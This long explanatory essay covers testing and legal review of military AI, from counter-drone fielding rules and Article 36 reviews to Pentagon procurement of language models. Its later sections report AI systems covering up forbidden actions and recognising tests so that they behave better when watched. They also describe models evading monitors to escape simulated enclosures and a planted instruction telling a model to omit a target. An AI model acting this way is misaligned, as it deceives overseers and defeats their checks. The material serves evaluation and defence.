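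Suppose the Army has tested an anti-drone gun at a desert base and the Navy wants the same model for a port. If the Navy repeated all the trials, it would spend months confirming that the barrel doesn't overheat and that the stop button works, although the Army's results on both still apply. The false-alarm rate may differ, because a port has gulls, cranes and small boats that the gun's recognition software was not exposed to in the desert. A good reviewer would accept the Army's results on the barrel and the button, and ask for a short trial at the port to measure false alarms.

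Whether this happens depends on how officials interpret the words "use" and "material change". Both uses are base defence, so an official in a hurry could call them the same. "Material change" is also hard to apply to learned software. If the contractor retrains the gun's recogniser, nobody can tell from the parameters whether the change created a new risk. Officials need test results to decide whether the change was material, but under the rule they are not supposed to repeat the safety review unless it was. They could solve this by running a fixed set of quick tests after every retraining and repeating the full review if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

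The requirement for interim approvals is sensible for similar reasons. The Navy could approve the gun for six months, for use only when no friendly aircraft are near, and collect evidence in the meantime. The approval would then lapse unless renewed. The rule still requires some testing first, which makes it much safer than a waiver.

The memo also puts pressure on officials who refuse requests. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a refusal must include a signed explanation and go to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the Secretary's office. The department's announcement mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. An official who is unsure about a gun therefore has a personal reason to approve it. Requiring a signed explanation for both decisions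 would fix this with little extra work.

Hegseth issued a corrected version, dated 5 November, that removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to have helped with legal support and a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews will instead reach the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. This makes the task force, which exists to speed up fielding, the channel for legal advice as well. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must still record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

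### The argument over speed

Hegseth is right that delay can lead to deaths. Suppose ten drones attack a base each month and its present defences stop six. The maker of a new gun claims it would stop nine. If the claim is true, a two-month trial lets through six more drones than immediate use would. Testers don't normally record the harm from this delay in their reports, and they don't suffer it themselves.

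The gun could be worth using even if the claim is doubtful. With a hidden flaw, such as mistaking birds for drones, it would stop only three drones a month instead of nine. If the probability of such a flaw is p, the gun would stop an average of 9 − 6p drones a month, which is better than the present six as long as p is below one half. The base would also notice within weeks if the gun did badly, and could go back to its old defences.

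The answer changes if the flaw could make the gun fire at a friendly helicopter. Even if the chance is only 5%, few commanders would accept that risk to stop six more drones, and the first sign of the flaw might be a crash. The interim approval helps again here, because the base can get most of the benefit during the trial by operating the gun only when no helicopters are flying.

Early use is therefore easiest to defend when troops can see a failure quickly and undo its effects. The munition that hunts for missile batteries meets neither condition, because its operator may never learn what it hit and nobody can undo the strike. Rare, serious errors, such as mistaking an ambulance for a launcher, also take the longest trials to detect, and a few weeks of apparently good results in the field cannot replace those trials.

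Fielding untested systems can also waste time. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to PureSource News. Less dramatic failures matter too. If two out of three alarms are wrong and no trial results explain why, an analyst may soon stop looking at them. The air force would then have gained nothing by fielding the recogniser quickly. Even the administration's policy of speed leaves room for tests, since the White House memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and robust and calls for rigorous measures, including testing.

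Cutting tests may also save less time than supporters hope. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and argued that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible. When a programme reaches its final trials with unready technology, the trials will appear to be causing the delay, but skipping them would leave troops to find the same faults later.

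Neither side has good figures. The Pentagon doesn't publish how long AI systems spend in tests compared with waiting for a signature, or how often tests have found a serious fault. Most of the counter-drone memo shortens the wait and reuses existing evidence, which reduces safety little as long as the old evidence fits the new use. The Barrier Removal Board, however, can remove the test itself, which leaves an official to accept a risk that nobody has measured.

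Directive 3000.09 would probably impose no requirements on the missile-battery recogniser, because it flies on an unarmed drone and can't fire. If the air force counted it as part of a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target. It would then need realistic tests and retests but no senior review. If the air force put the same network in a munition that attacked whatever it recognised, the munition would need approval from the senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary waived that requirement.

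## Legal review of new weapons and the problem of learned behaviour

Lawyers take part in both of the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and the counter-drone memo generally gives them no more than ten days. The Pentagon requires these checks under its own policy, while most other countries must carry them out under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

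### What Article 36 requires

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review covers every rule that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law as well as the law of armed conflict.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but few seem to comply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article that put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, but secrecy probably explains only part of the gap.

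The United States and Israel are the only states outside the protocol that are known to review new weapons. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel praises legal reviews but does not call them a customary duty. Buchan argues that all states have a narrower duty because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. That duty would require a review before a weapon enters service, but not while engineers are studying or developing it.

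A reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies. The reviewer then looks for a specific ban, such as the one on chemical weapons, and then for a general rule that the weapon would break, such as the ban on causing unnecessary suffering. The review considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

A legal review often produces a set of conditions instead of a yes or no. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of when they may use it. Such conditions resemble an operational design domain (ODD), but they are meant to keep the weapon's use lawful.

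The protocol doesn't specify who does the review. It could be a committee, a single official or a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, but the reviewer must understand the test results and how engineers trained the system. A state that buys a weapon must also do its own review and may not rely solely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's review, so the law requires a second-party assessment for imported weapons.

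### Turning the law into test requirements

Article 36 requires a legal conclusion but doesn't specify the evidence. For a system that helps to choose targets, the reviewer will mostly need evidence about three rules on attacks:

| Rule | What an attacker must do | What testers can measure | What the commander must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Aim only at military targets | Error rates for each class of object, such as ambulances, buses and tractors | Whether this particular object is a military target now |
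| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | How accurately software estimates the number of people near a target | How much the advantage is worth, and how much harm is excessive |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians | How late an operator can cancel a strike, and how often a second check catches a mistake | Which steps are feasible at the time |

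To meet the test requirement for distinction, the missile-battery recogniser may mistake no more than one ambulance in 1,000 for a missile battery. The air force set this limit because the law sets no acceptable error rate.

In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) argues that legal reviews should be based on tests. Callahan wants reviewers to ask whether a particular system performs its task lawfully in a particular context, rather than whether AI can be trustworthy. The tests would match the system's mission, independent teams would deliberately try to make it act unlawfully, and testing would continue throughout its service. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops such tests and would benefit from more of them.

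In one of Callahan's examples, a drone watches a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and irregular fighters use. Callahan thinks that tests on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes could show, with extremely high confidence, that the system can tell civilians' trucks from fighters' trucks. But this is impossible if nothing in the images distinguishes them. The system will then flag both at the same rate, so in the earlier formula the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, and the share of correct alarms equals the base rate p. If fighters use 20 of the 100 trucks in an area, one alarm in five will be correct, however the contractor trains the system or sets the threshold. Tests can reveal this limit, and the reviewer can then require other intelligence before a strike.

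Proportionality is harder to test because it depends on the military situation. Suppose five people live beside a missile battery. Destroying the battery may be worth a great deal on the night before an air raid and very little once the enemy has run out of missiles. The expected harm and the image are the same in both cases. Testers can check whether software counts the five people correctly, but they can't decide months earlier whether a strike would be excessive.

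Callahan suggests using simulated scenarios to test generative AI that proposes plans of attack. Testers would see whether it offers alternatives, such as a smaller bomb or a different angle, that achieve a similar effect with less danger to a nearby school. This is a fair test, because of two plans that achieve the same result, the one that harms fewer civilians is better. Callahan also wants to test whether the system recognises when harm would be excessive. Someone would have to write the correct answers in advance, so a high score would show that the system agrees with whoever wrote them. A commander could face different facts or reasonably weigh the same facts differently.

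Testers can measure only some aspects of precautions. If a bus drives towards the target after launch, the operator may have to cancel the strike. Testers can measure how many seconds before impact the operator can still cancel it, and how often operators notice the bus in time. They can't determine whether a commander under fire could have waited another hour for better pictures.

Afina and Mannsperger warn that testing a system for just one of reliability, robustness and security gives only partial assurance. A lawyer who sees only reliability results will know how often the recogniser misidentifies ambulances in ordinary conditions, but not how often it does so in snow or after someone has tampered with the video feed.

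Buchan raises the best objection to relying on test results, though not in reply to Callahan. Buchan argues that even if a weapon has an excellent record of distinguishing civilians from combatants, that record may be "more luck than judgement" without a sound technical explanation. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a recogniser that mistook one ambulance in 100 for a launcher would almost certainly make an error in 2,995 independent trials.

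The objection is stronger when applied to new conditions, because a lawyer who saw only the trial results of the network that had learned to detect tyre tracks would have no reason to restrict its use. Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, or refuse it. Since nobody can fully explain a large neural network, such restrictions should be the normal result of a review, and reviewers should use test results to decide where they apply.

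### Software that may not count as a weapon

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, but not everything an army uses. A decision-support system such as the recogniser doesn't injure anyone by itself. Whether it needs a review depends mainly on what counts as a "means" of warfare. Buchan uses a definition that covers non-weapon equipment if it directly affects a force's ability to attack.

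Buchan applies this definition to two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets. Analysts check the suggestions, and officers make the final decisions. Buchan concludes that both systems are means of warfare and need a legal review, because they help people choose whom or what to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need one.

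States differ on what needs a legal review. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means of warfare more generally, so targeting software needs a review only if it is an integral part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a state reviewing a missile system must also consider a targeting sensor bought as part of that system. An air force that bought the same sensor under a separate contract might argue that no review was necessary, although the danger to an ambulance crew would be the same.

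A better rule would require review of any software that proposes or locates targets, however the state buys it. It would cover the recogniser but not weather forecasts or spare-parts software, which affect attacks less directly.

### When the place or the model changes

A learned system can behave differently when its surroundings change, whereas a rifle works in much the same way in any country. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, an undated set of non-binding recommendations, therefore calls for testing before every move to a different operational environment. It also says tests should produce the evidence legal reviewers need.

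Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons, so moving an old one doesn't clearly trigger another review. In Buchan's view, a weapon becomes new when it is materially changed. The UK Ministry of Defence has used a broader rule, that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. The broader rule suits learned systems better. If the air force moved the recogniser from farmland to a desert port, the software would be the same, but the lawyer's evidence about ambulances would no longer apply.

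Retraining raises the opposite problem, because the software changes while its purpose stays the same. Buchan writes that software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's networks, but a drone doesn't need one if they make it lighter to save fuel. A retrained recogniser falls somewhere between these clear cases, because it still looks for missile batteries but may make different mistakes.

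Suppose retraining raises the detection rate from 95% to 97% but also raises the error rate for ambulances from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. A lawyer should treat this as a material change, even if an engineer might call it a small improvement, because the expected number of errors among 5,000 ambulances rises from 5 to 15. A quick test might not detect the difference, since the retrained version has about a 41% chance of making no errors in 300 independent trials with ambulances. The tests that decide whether a new legal review is necessary must therefore include enough protected objects to detect such changes, even if this makes the tests slower.

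Australia's guidance says that reviews of autonomous weapons will continue throughout the weapons' service life. Buchan thinks this need not be a legal duty and would require a new review only after a material change. As with the counter-drone memo, someone would need test results to recognise such a change.

### Iterative assessment

People sometimes discover a fault that was always in a system, without any change to the software or its surroundings. Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that most rules on repeating reviews miss this case.

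In Kwik's hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads the pattern on traditional local clothing when it is seen from one angle. The army had tested the drones on typical local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons have similar accidents, and each may treat its own as an isolated malfunction. The drones haven't changed since their review, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification wouldn't apply.

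Kwik proposes to continue the assessment from development and testing into use:

- **Before use**, lawyers review the system on the evidence available and treat their approval as provisional.
- **During use**, units record harm to civilians and share reports with each other and with their superiors. The system can help by logging its inputs and outputs.
- **After a warning**, commanders reduce the danger at once, without waiting for engineers to find the exact cause.
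- **At the next review**, lawyers use the new information to keep, restrict or withdraw the approval.

In the drone example, commanders would know only that the victims were local civilians. Kwik says commanders could stop using the drones, use them only where no local civilians are present, or keep them for defence in such places. They should not merely avoid people in distinctively patterned clothing, because at that stage the clothing is only a suspected cause. Lawyers could later prohibit the drones in regions where people commonly wear such clothing.

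Kwik presents the scheme as good practice, not as existing law, because Article 36 refers to study, development, acquisition and adoption but not to later use. Kwik also accepts that continuous monitoring and repeated reviews may be a heavy burden for states with few resources. A small army may have no engineers to interpret the logs and no spare drones to inspect strike sites.

Large states have difficulties too. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that the United States devotes too few resources to collecting data after attacks. Most assessments after strikes focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim rather than whether it harmed civilians.

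States could reduce the burden by requiring manufacturers to build in monitoring, as Kwik suggests, or by pooling reports. Suppose ten small air forces use the same recogniser and each discovers one misidentified ambulance in a year. Each might dismiss its own case as an accident, but a shared register would show ten similar mistakes. Each state would still have to reach its own legal conclusion. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, as it would be for a shared repository of tests.

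A more basic weakness of iterative assessment is that it can prevent an accident from happening again only if somebody learns about the first one, which may never happen after a strike deep in enemy territory. It is therefore most useful where troops or independent observers can reach the site. Elsewhere, the reviewer has to rely more on trials beforehand and set stricter conditions.

### What international texts say about testing

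Article 36 binds the parties to the protocol, but it doesn't mention testing. Most of the texts that do are voluntary. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It calls for legal reviews and for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. For systems that continue to learn, this includes checks that critical safety features haven't degraded.

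The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also produce non-binding declarations. The 2024 text from Seoul calls for safeguards against malfunctions and bias but sets no test standards. At the third summit, in Spain in 2026, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign the joint declaration, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The declaration therefore lacks the support of several states that are building these systems.

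The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, could produce a binding text, but only on lethal autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), said that states "should" conduct legal reviews and tests, including realistic simulations. It said they should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This is a useful criterion for deciding when retraining calls for a review, because it depends on what the weapon does and not on how much of the software has changed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in a January 2026 consultation pointed out that these were recommendations, not obligations.

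The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting, the group's chair said the report includes a requirement that the use and expected effects of these weapons can be understood. Austria complained that a few delegations had caused deletions and major changes at the last minute.

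The final report uses the stronger word "must" for legal reviews of weapons. However, one delegation, apparently Türkiye's, said that the word only reflects states' existing duties. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the delegation added that this also applies to states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye.

The December draft also prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. In a treaty, this rule could do more to make states test weapons than the clause on tests, because a state could hardly claim to anticipate the effects of a weapon with learned behaviour without trial results. But the rule doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be, so states could still disagree about how much testing is enough.

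In November 2026 the convention's parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for at the UN General Assembly in October. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. The talks have so far created no binding duty to test.

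Even a strong treaty would probably leave out the missile-battery recogniser. The December draft covered only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. ICRC (2026), a Red Cross committee working paper on the July draft, called that draft's definition the foundation for all the other provisions and urged states not to narrow it. Even without narrowing, the definition excludes decision-support software, because a person makes the decision to attack.

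Buchan's reading of Article 36 would require the air force of a state party to the protocol to review the recogniser as a means of warfare. Its lawyers would need error rates for ambulances and other protected objects in each region where the drone will fly, and could require a second source of intelligence before any strike. The US Air Force might not have to review the same software unless it formed an integral part of a weapon.

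## Language models bought for military use

Armed forces are also buying large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can then translate, answer questions, write software and carry out multi-step tasks. The same model may help both a clerk with a travel form and an intelligence analyst, so lawyers reviewing it may not know what it will be used for, unlike those reviewing the missile-battery recogniser. The Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI excludes generative AI, but the War Department says more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its generative AI platform by May 2026.

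### Why the usual method strains

Suppose the air force gives its analysts a language model that reads the recogniser's alarms alongside field reports and intercepted messages. The model answers their questions about this material and drafts a list of launcher locations for strike planners.

The model has no single error rate, because analysts use it for different tasks. Suppose it gets 2% of translations and 30% of questions about obscure enemy units wrong. On a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of 90% translations and 10% such questions, its error rate would be 4.8%. For an analyst who uses it equally for both, the rate would be 16%. Testers of the recogniser could report a separate rate for each class of object, but nobody can list everything that analysts will ask a language model.

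The language model also lacks a bounded operational design domain (ODD). The recogniser's ODD can be stated in one sentence covering daylight, weather and terrain, but a language model accepts almost any text. Testers therefore can't estimate the share of real inputs that will fall outside the tested conditions. That share accounted for most of the recogniser's worst-case error rate.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Testers who ask 100 questions 30 times each will have 3,000 answers, but they will still have tested the model on only 100 questions.

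In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that because generative models do many tasks and change constantly, armed forces can no longer test a system once and deploy it indefinitely. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of release. If three models each had ten approved uses and a new version every two months, testers would have 180 combinations to assess each year.

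The maker normally holds the training data and the model's parameters, so a buyer can't easily tell whether the test questions were in the training data. If 40% of them were, a model that answered all of those correctly and 70% of the rest would score 82%. A buyer can negotiate access to the data or choose a model whose parameters are public, though the training data may still be secret.

### What the Pentagon has approved

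On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available. Some of the companies mainly supply computing infrastructure, so the agreements don't provide eight competing models.

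The approvals cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, for secret and more highly classified data. GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Those models cleared Impact Level 5, for sensitive unclassified data.

An Impact Level shows that a hosting environment meets the department's rules for holding data. This conformity assessment covers only the environment, so a model running there could still mistranslate an order. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has grown from one vendor to eight without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity.

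The Pentagon has also been replacing an Anthropic model already in service. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded to use them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products. In August 2026 a federal district judge ruled the designation illegal, but a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

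Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said that the move from Anthropic to other vendors was about 90% complete on classified systems by 10 September, and that the Maven targeting platform had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than either, but speed and popularity don't show how often a model is wrong.

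Swapping one language model for another is a bigger change than retraining the recogniser overnight. Engineers may have spent months tailoring their instructions to the old model, and analysts may have learned where it tends to make mistakes. The UK's rules would require tests of both old and new behaviour after such a change.

Michael argues persuasively for using several vendors, since a force with only one has no alternative if that vendor's model falls behind. But a spare model helps in an emergency only if somebody has already tested it for the job.

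### Mystic Depot

The Pentagon has recognised that it needs a faster way to test these models. On 11 March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in asking companies for a common test system called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes a set of benchmarks based on government work and a "harness", the software that connects to a model, runs the tests, scores the answers and reports the results. The harness would have to work with any vendor's model, including on computers with no outside connection.

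| What the government wanted to test | How testers might apply it to the air force's model |
|---|---|
| Mission tasks, broken into measurable parts | Find every launcher mentioned in 50 field reports, with its location and the date of the sighting |
| People alone, AI alone and the two together | Compare lists drafted by analysts, by the model, and by analysts who check the model's drafts |
| Weak or broken networks | Cut the link to the data centre halfway through a task |
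| Automated attacks | Plant a sentence in an intercepted document that instructs the model to leave out one launcher |

The attack in the last row works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads in the same form, as text. An enemy who expects the air force to feed intercepted messages into a model can put instructions for the model in those messages.

Trials with people are the hardest to automate. Suppose unaided analysts make a serious mistake in 8% of their summaries and the model makes one in 10% of its own. If analysts who check the model's drafts catch three in ten of these mistakes, the team's rate is 7%, slightly better than either alone. Testers would need nearly 11,000 summaries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7% and 8% at the usual significance level. If the team's rate were 4%, about 550 from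 each would be enough.

Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage users to defer to a model too much. A test of the model alone can't measure that, but officials in a hurry may be tempted to leave users out because a computer could run such a test overnight.

According to ExecutiveGov, the government also wanted benchmarks that vendors couldn't game, with fair baselines that vendors would set by running open models. Such a baseline can show whether a new model beats an older one, but not whether either is good enough to locate targets. The government did ask for benchmarks that define a good score, according to the announcement Peck quotes in Military Times. But how high a score is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a software supplier shouldn't decide that.

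Companies had until 24 March to respond. Under DIU's rules, such a call may or may not lead to a prototype agreement. No award seems to have become public by early December 2026, but the government may have made one without announcing it, so it is unclear whether any part of the system exists.

In July 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, introduced its AI Technology Evaluation, a civilian project that addresses the problem of leaked test questions. Outside organisations supply original datasets that nobody else can see, and NIST measures models on them. The project will grade performance only in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). An armed force could do the same with its own secret documents, provided the model runs where its maker can't record the questions.

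### Old figures and new models

Kane and Chaudhry cite results from HalluLens, a general benchmark published in April 2025, to support their concern about reliability. Frontier models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and made up details about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what the Pentagon runs today, but they show how widely results can vary with the model and the type of question.

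HalluLens also tests a different task from the air force's. It scores a model's answers to factual questions, whereas the air force's model would work from reports it is given. To measure its reliability, testers could take several hundred reports that the maker has never seen, have two analysts independently list the launchers in each, and count how many the model omits or invents. They would need to include reports that mention no launchers, since a model that always lists some would otherwise score well.

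Even that test would cover only one question per report. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper in which the company argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. The problem grows when a model works in many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that nobody corrects, and the errors are independent, a 20-step task goes wrong about 18% of the time.

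### The safety co-option argument

Some critics think better benchmarks would still be the wrong kind of evidence. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its original meaning. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power.

Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr held that engineers in a democracy should measure risks, while society decides which to accept. Engineers can then check a system against the agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West say nobody has agreed such limits for AI, so companies that profit from selling it have in effect set their own.

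As an example of proper limits, they give safety integrity levels, a scale for how often a protective system may fail when called on. The last column here applies the earlier arithmetic for clean trials:

| Level | Permitted failure rate | Error-free trials needed to show it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

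Each number of trials is enough to show that the failure rate is below the upper end of the range. But a tester can't count failures until someone has defined the task and what qualifies as a failure. A capability evaluation, which measures how well a model does a range of general tasks, defines neither for a particular military use. Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

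Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar objection to red-teaming. In cyber security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful text. Khlaaf and Myers West think the proper equivalent would be stress tests at the edge of a system's stated conditions, but a general-purpose model has no stated conditions. They also reject average human performance as a pass mark, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. Their position conflicts with the UK rule that lets a team argue that a system is no riskier than the people it replaces.

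A defender of capability tests could reply that a system without a fixed purpose can't be tested for fitness for purpose, so only general tests suit it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for standard military benchmarks and notes that they are particularly lacking for open-ended uses, but it doesn't claim that only general tests are suitable.

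Nobody can test every use of a language model in advance, and general tests can reveal weaknesses that affect many uses, such as obeying instructions planted in a document. But even a model without a fixed purpose is used for a particular purpose each time. When air force analysts ask it for launcher locations, testers can measure how often those locations are wrong, and a high score on general knowledge is a poor substitute for that measurement.

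Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss as speculative the possibility that a model might undermine its safeguards. Since they wrote in April 2025, AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Traditional trials of whether a model finds launchers would probably not reveal such behaviour, so an assessor also needs some of the newer tests.

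### Approving one use at a time

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, argues in The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon should accredit a model for specific uses and never as "safe for government" in general (*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*). Under this proposal, a general model might organise the work, but narrower tools, each tested for its function, would carry it out.

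For the air force, approvals might look like this:

| Use | A likely mistake | Evidence before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in travel forms | A wrong date | General test results and a short trial |
| Summarising field reports | An omitted or invented unit | Several hundred unseen reports, and a trial of how often analysts notice errors |
| Listing launcher locations for strike planners | An ambulance listed as a launcher | Enough independent cases to meet a stated error limit, planted instructions, and a second source for every location |

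This is the best of the three positions because it puts the most testing where mistakes do the most harm. Testers could run the general tests once for each new version and share the results across all its uses. They would then repeat only the trials specific to each approved use, starting with the most dangerous.

Approvals like these are hard to enforce, though, because users can type any request into a chat window. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Staff under such an order will find unapproved uses. The War Department also says that personnel created hundreds of thousands of AI agents in GenAI.mil's first five months, which is far too many to assess individually.

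The air force could group low-risk uses under one approval and build separate tools for risky ones. A tool for summaries might accept only field reports, return only summaries, and log attempts to use it for anything else.

Testing each tool separately also leaves the connections between them untested. The recogniser might identify a launcher correctly and the mapping tool might convert coordinates correctly, but the language model might still give the mapping tool the wrong object's coordinates. The approval should therefore cover the whole chain from question to answer.

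### When a model can recognise a test

All these approvals assume that a model behaves in use as it did in testing. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested, makes that assumption doubtful. A test may contain unusually tidy documents, an invented place name or a suspiciously easy chance to break the rules. A model that notices these signs might follow its instructions more carefully than it would in real use.

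The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. It found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose testers run 1,000 independent cases and the model never does anything forbidden. The usual calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of forbidden behaviour. If the model suspected a test in 960 of the cases, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 40 cases without forbidden behaviour give a bound of about 7%. Testers would need about 25,000 cases in total to get the 0.3% bound for behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test.

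This calculation makes the worst-case assumption that the 960 cases provide no evidence about real use. A model may suspect that it is being tested and behave no differently, and it may also suspect a test during real work. The 96% figure measures only how often the suspicion arose, and the suspicion may have changed the outcome less often. But an assessor who can't rule out that it changed the outcome should quote the weaker bound.

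A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. A model that mistranslates a rare dialect will probably do so whether or not it detects a test. But it could leave a forbidden file unopened because it detects signs of monitoring.

More realistic tests would help. The air force could replay real tasks from its logs, with real documents and normal interruptions. A standard harness may make this harder, since it runs the same tests many times in a controlled setting, and an artificial setting could be easier to recognise as a test. The harness's managers would have to change the scenarios regularly while keeping the difficulty the same, so that results remain comparable.

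The European Defence Agency hoped that monitoring in service would make up for gaps in testing before deployment. For language models, the monitor is often another language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

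### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's answers and written reasoning are becoming less informative, assessors could examine the calculations that produce them. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal activity means. Assessors might use it to look for signs that a model has identified a likely test, or is planning something that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

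Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a change in the team's priorities on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim used to be to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into meaningful parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety uses that could produce results within about 18 months. Methods that translate internal activity into text have made good progress, and Anthropic bases its monitors for deployed models on them. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

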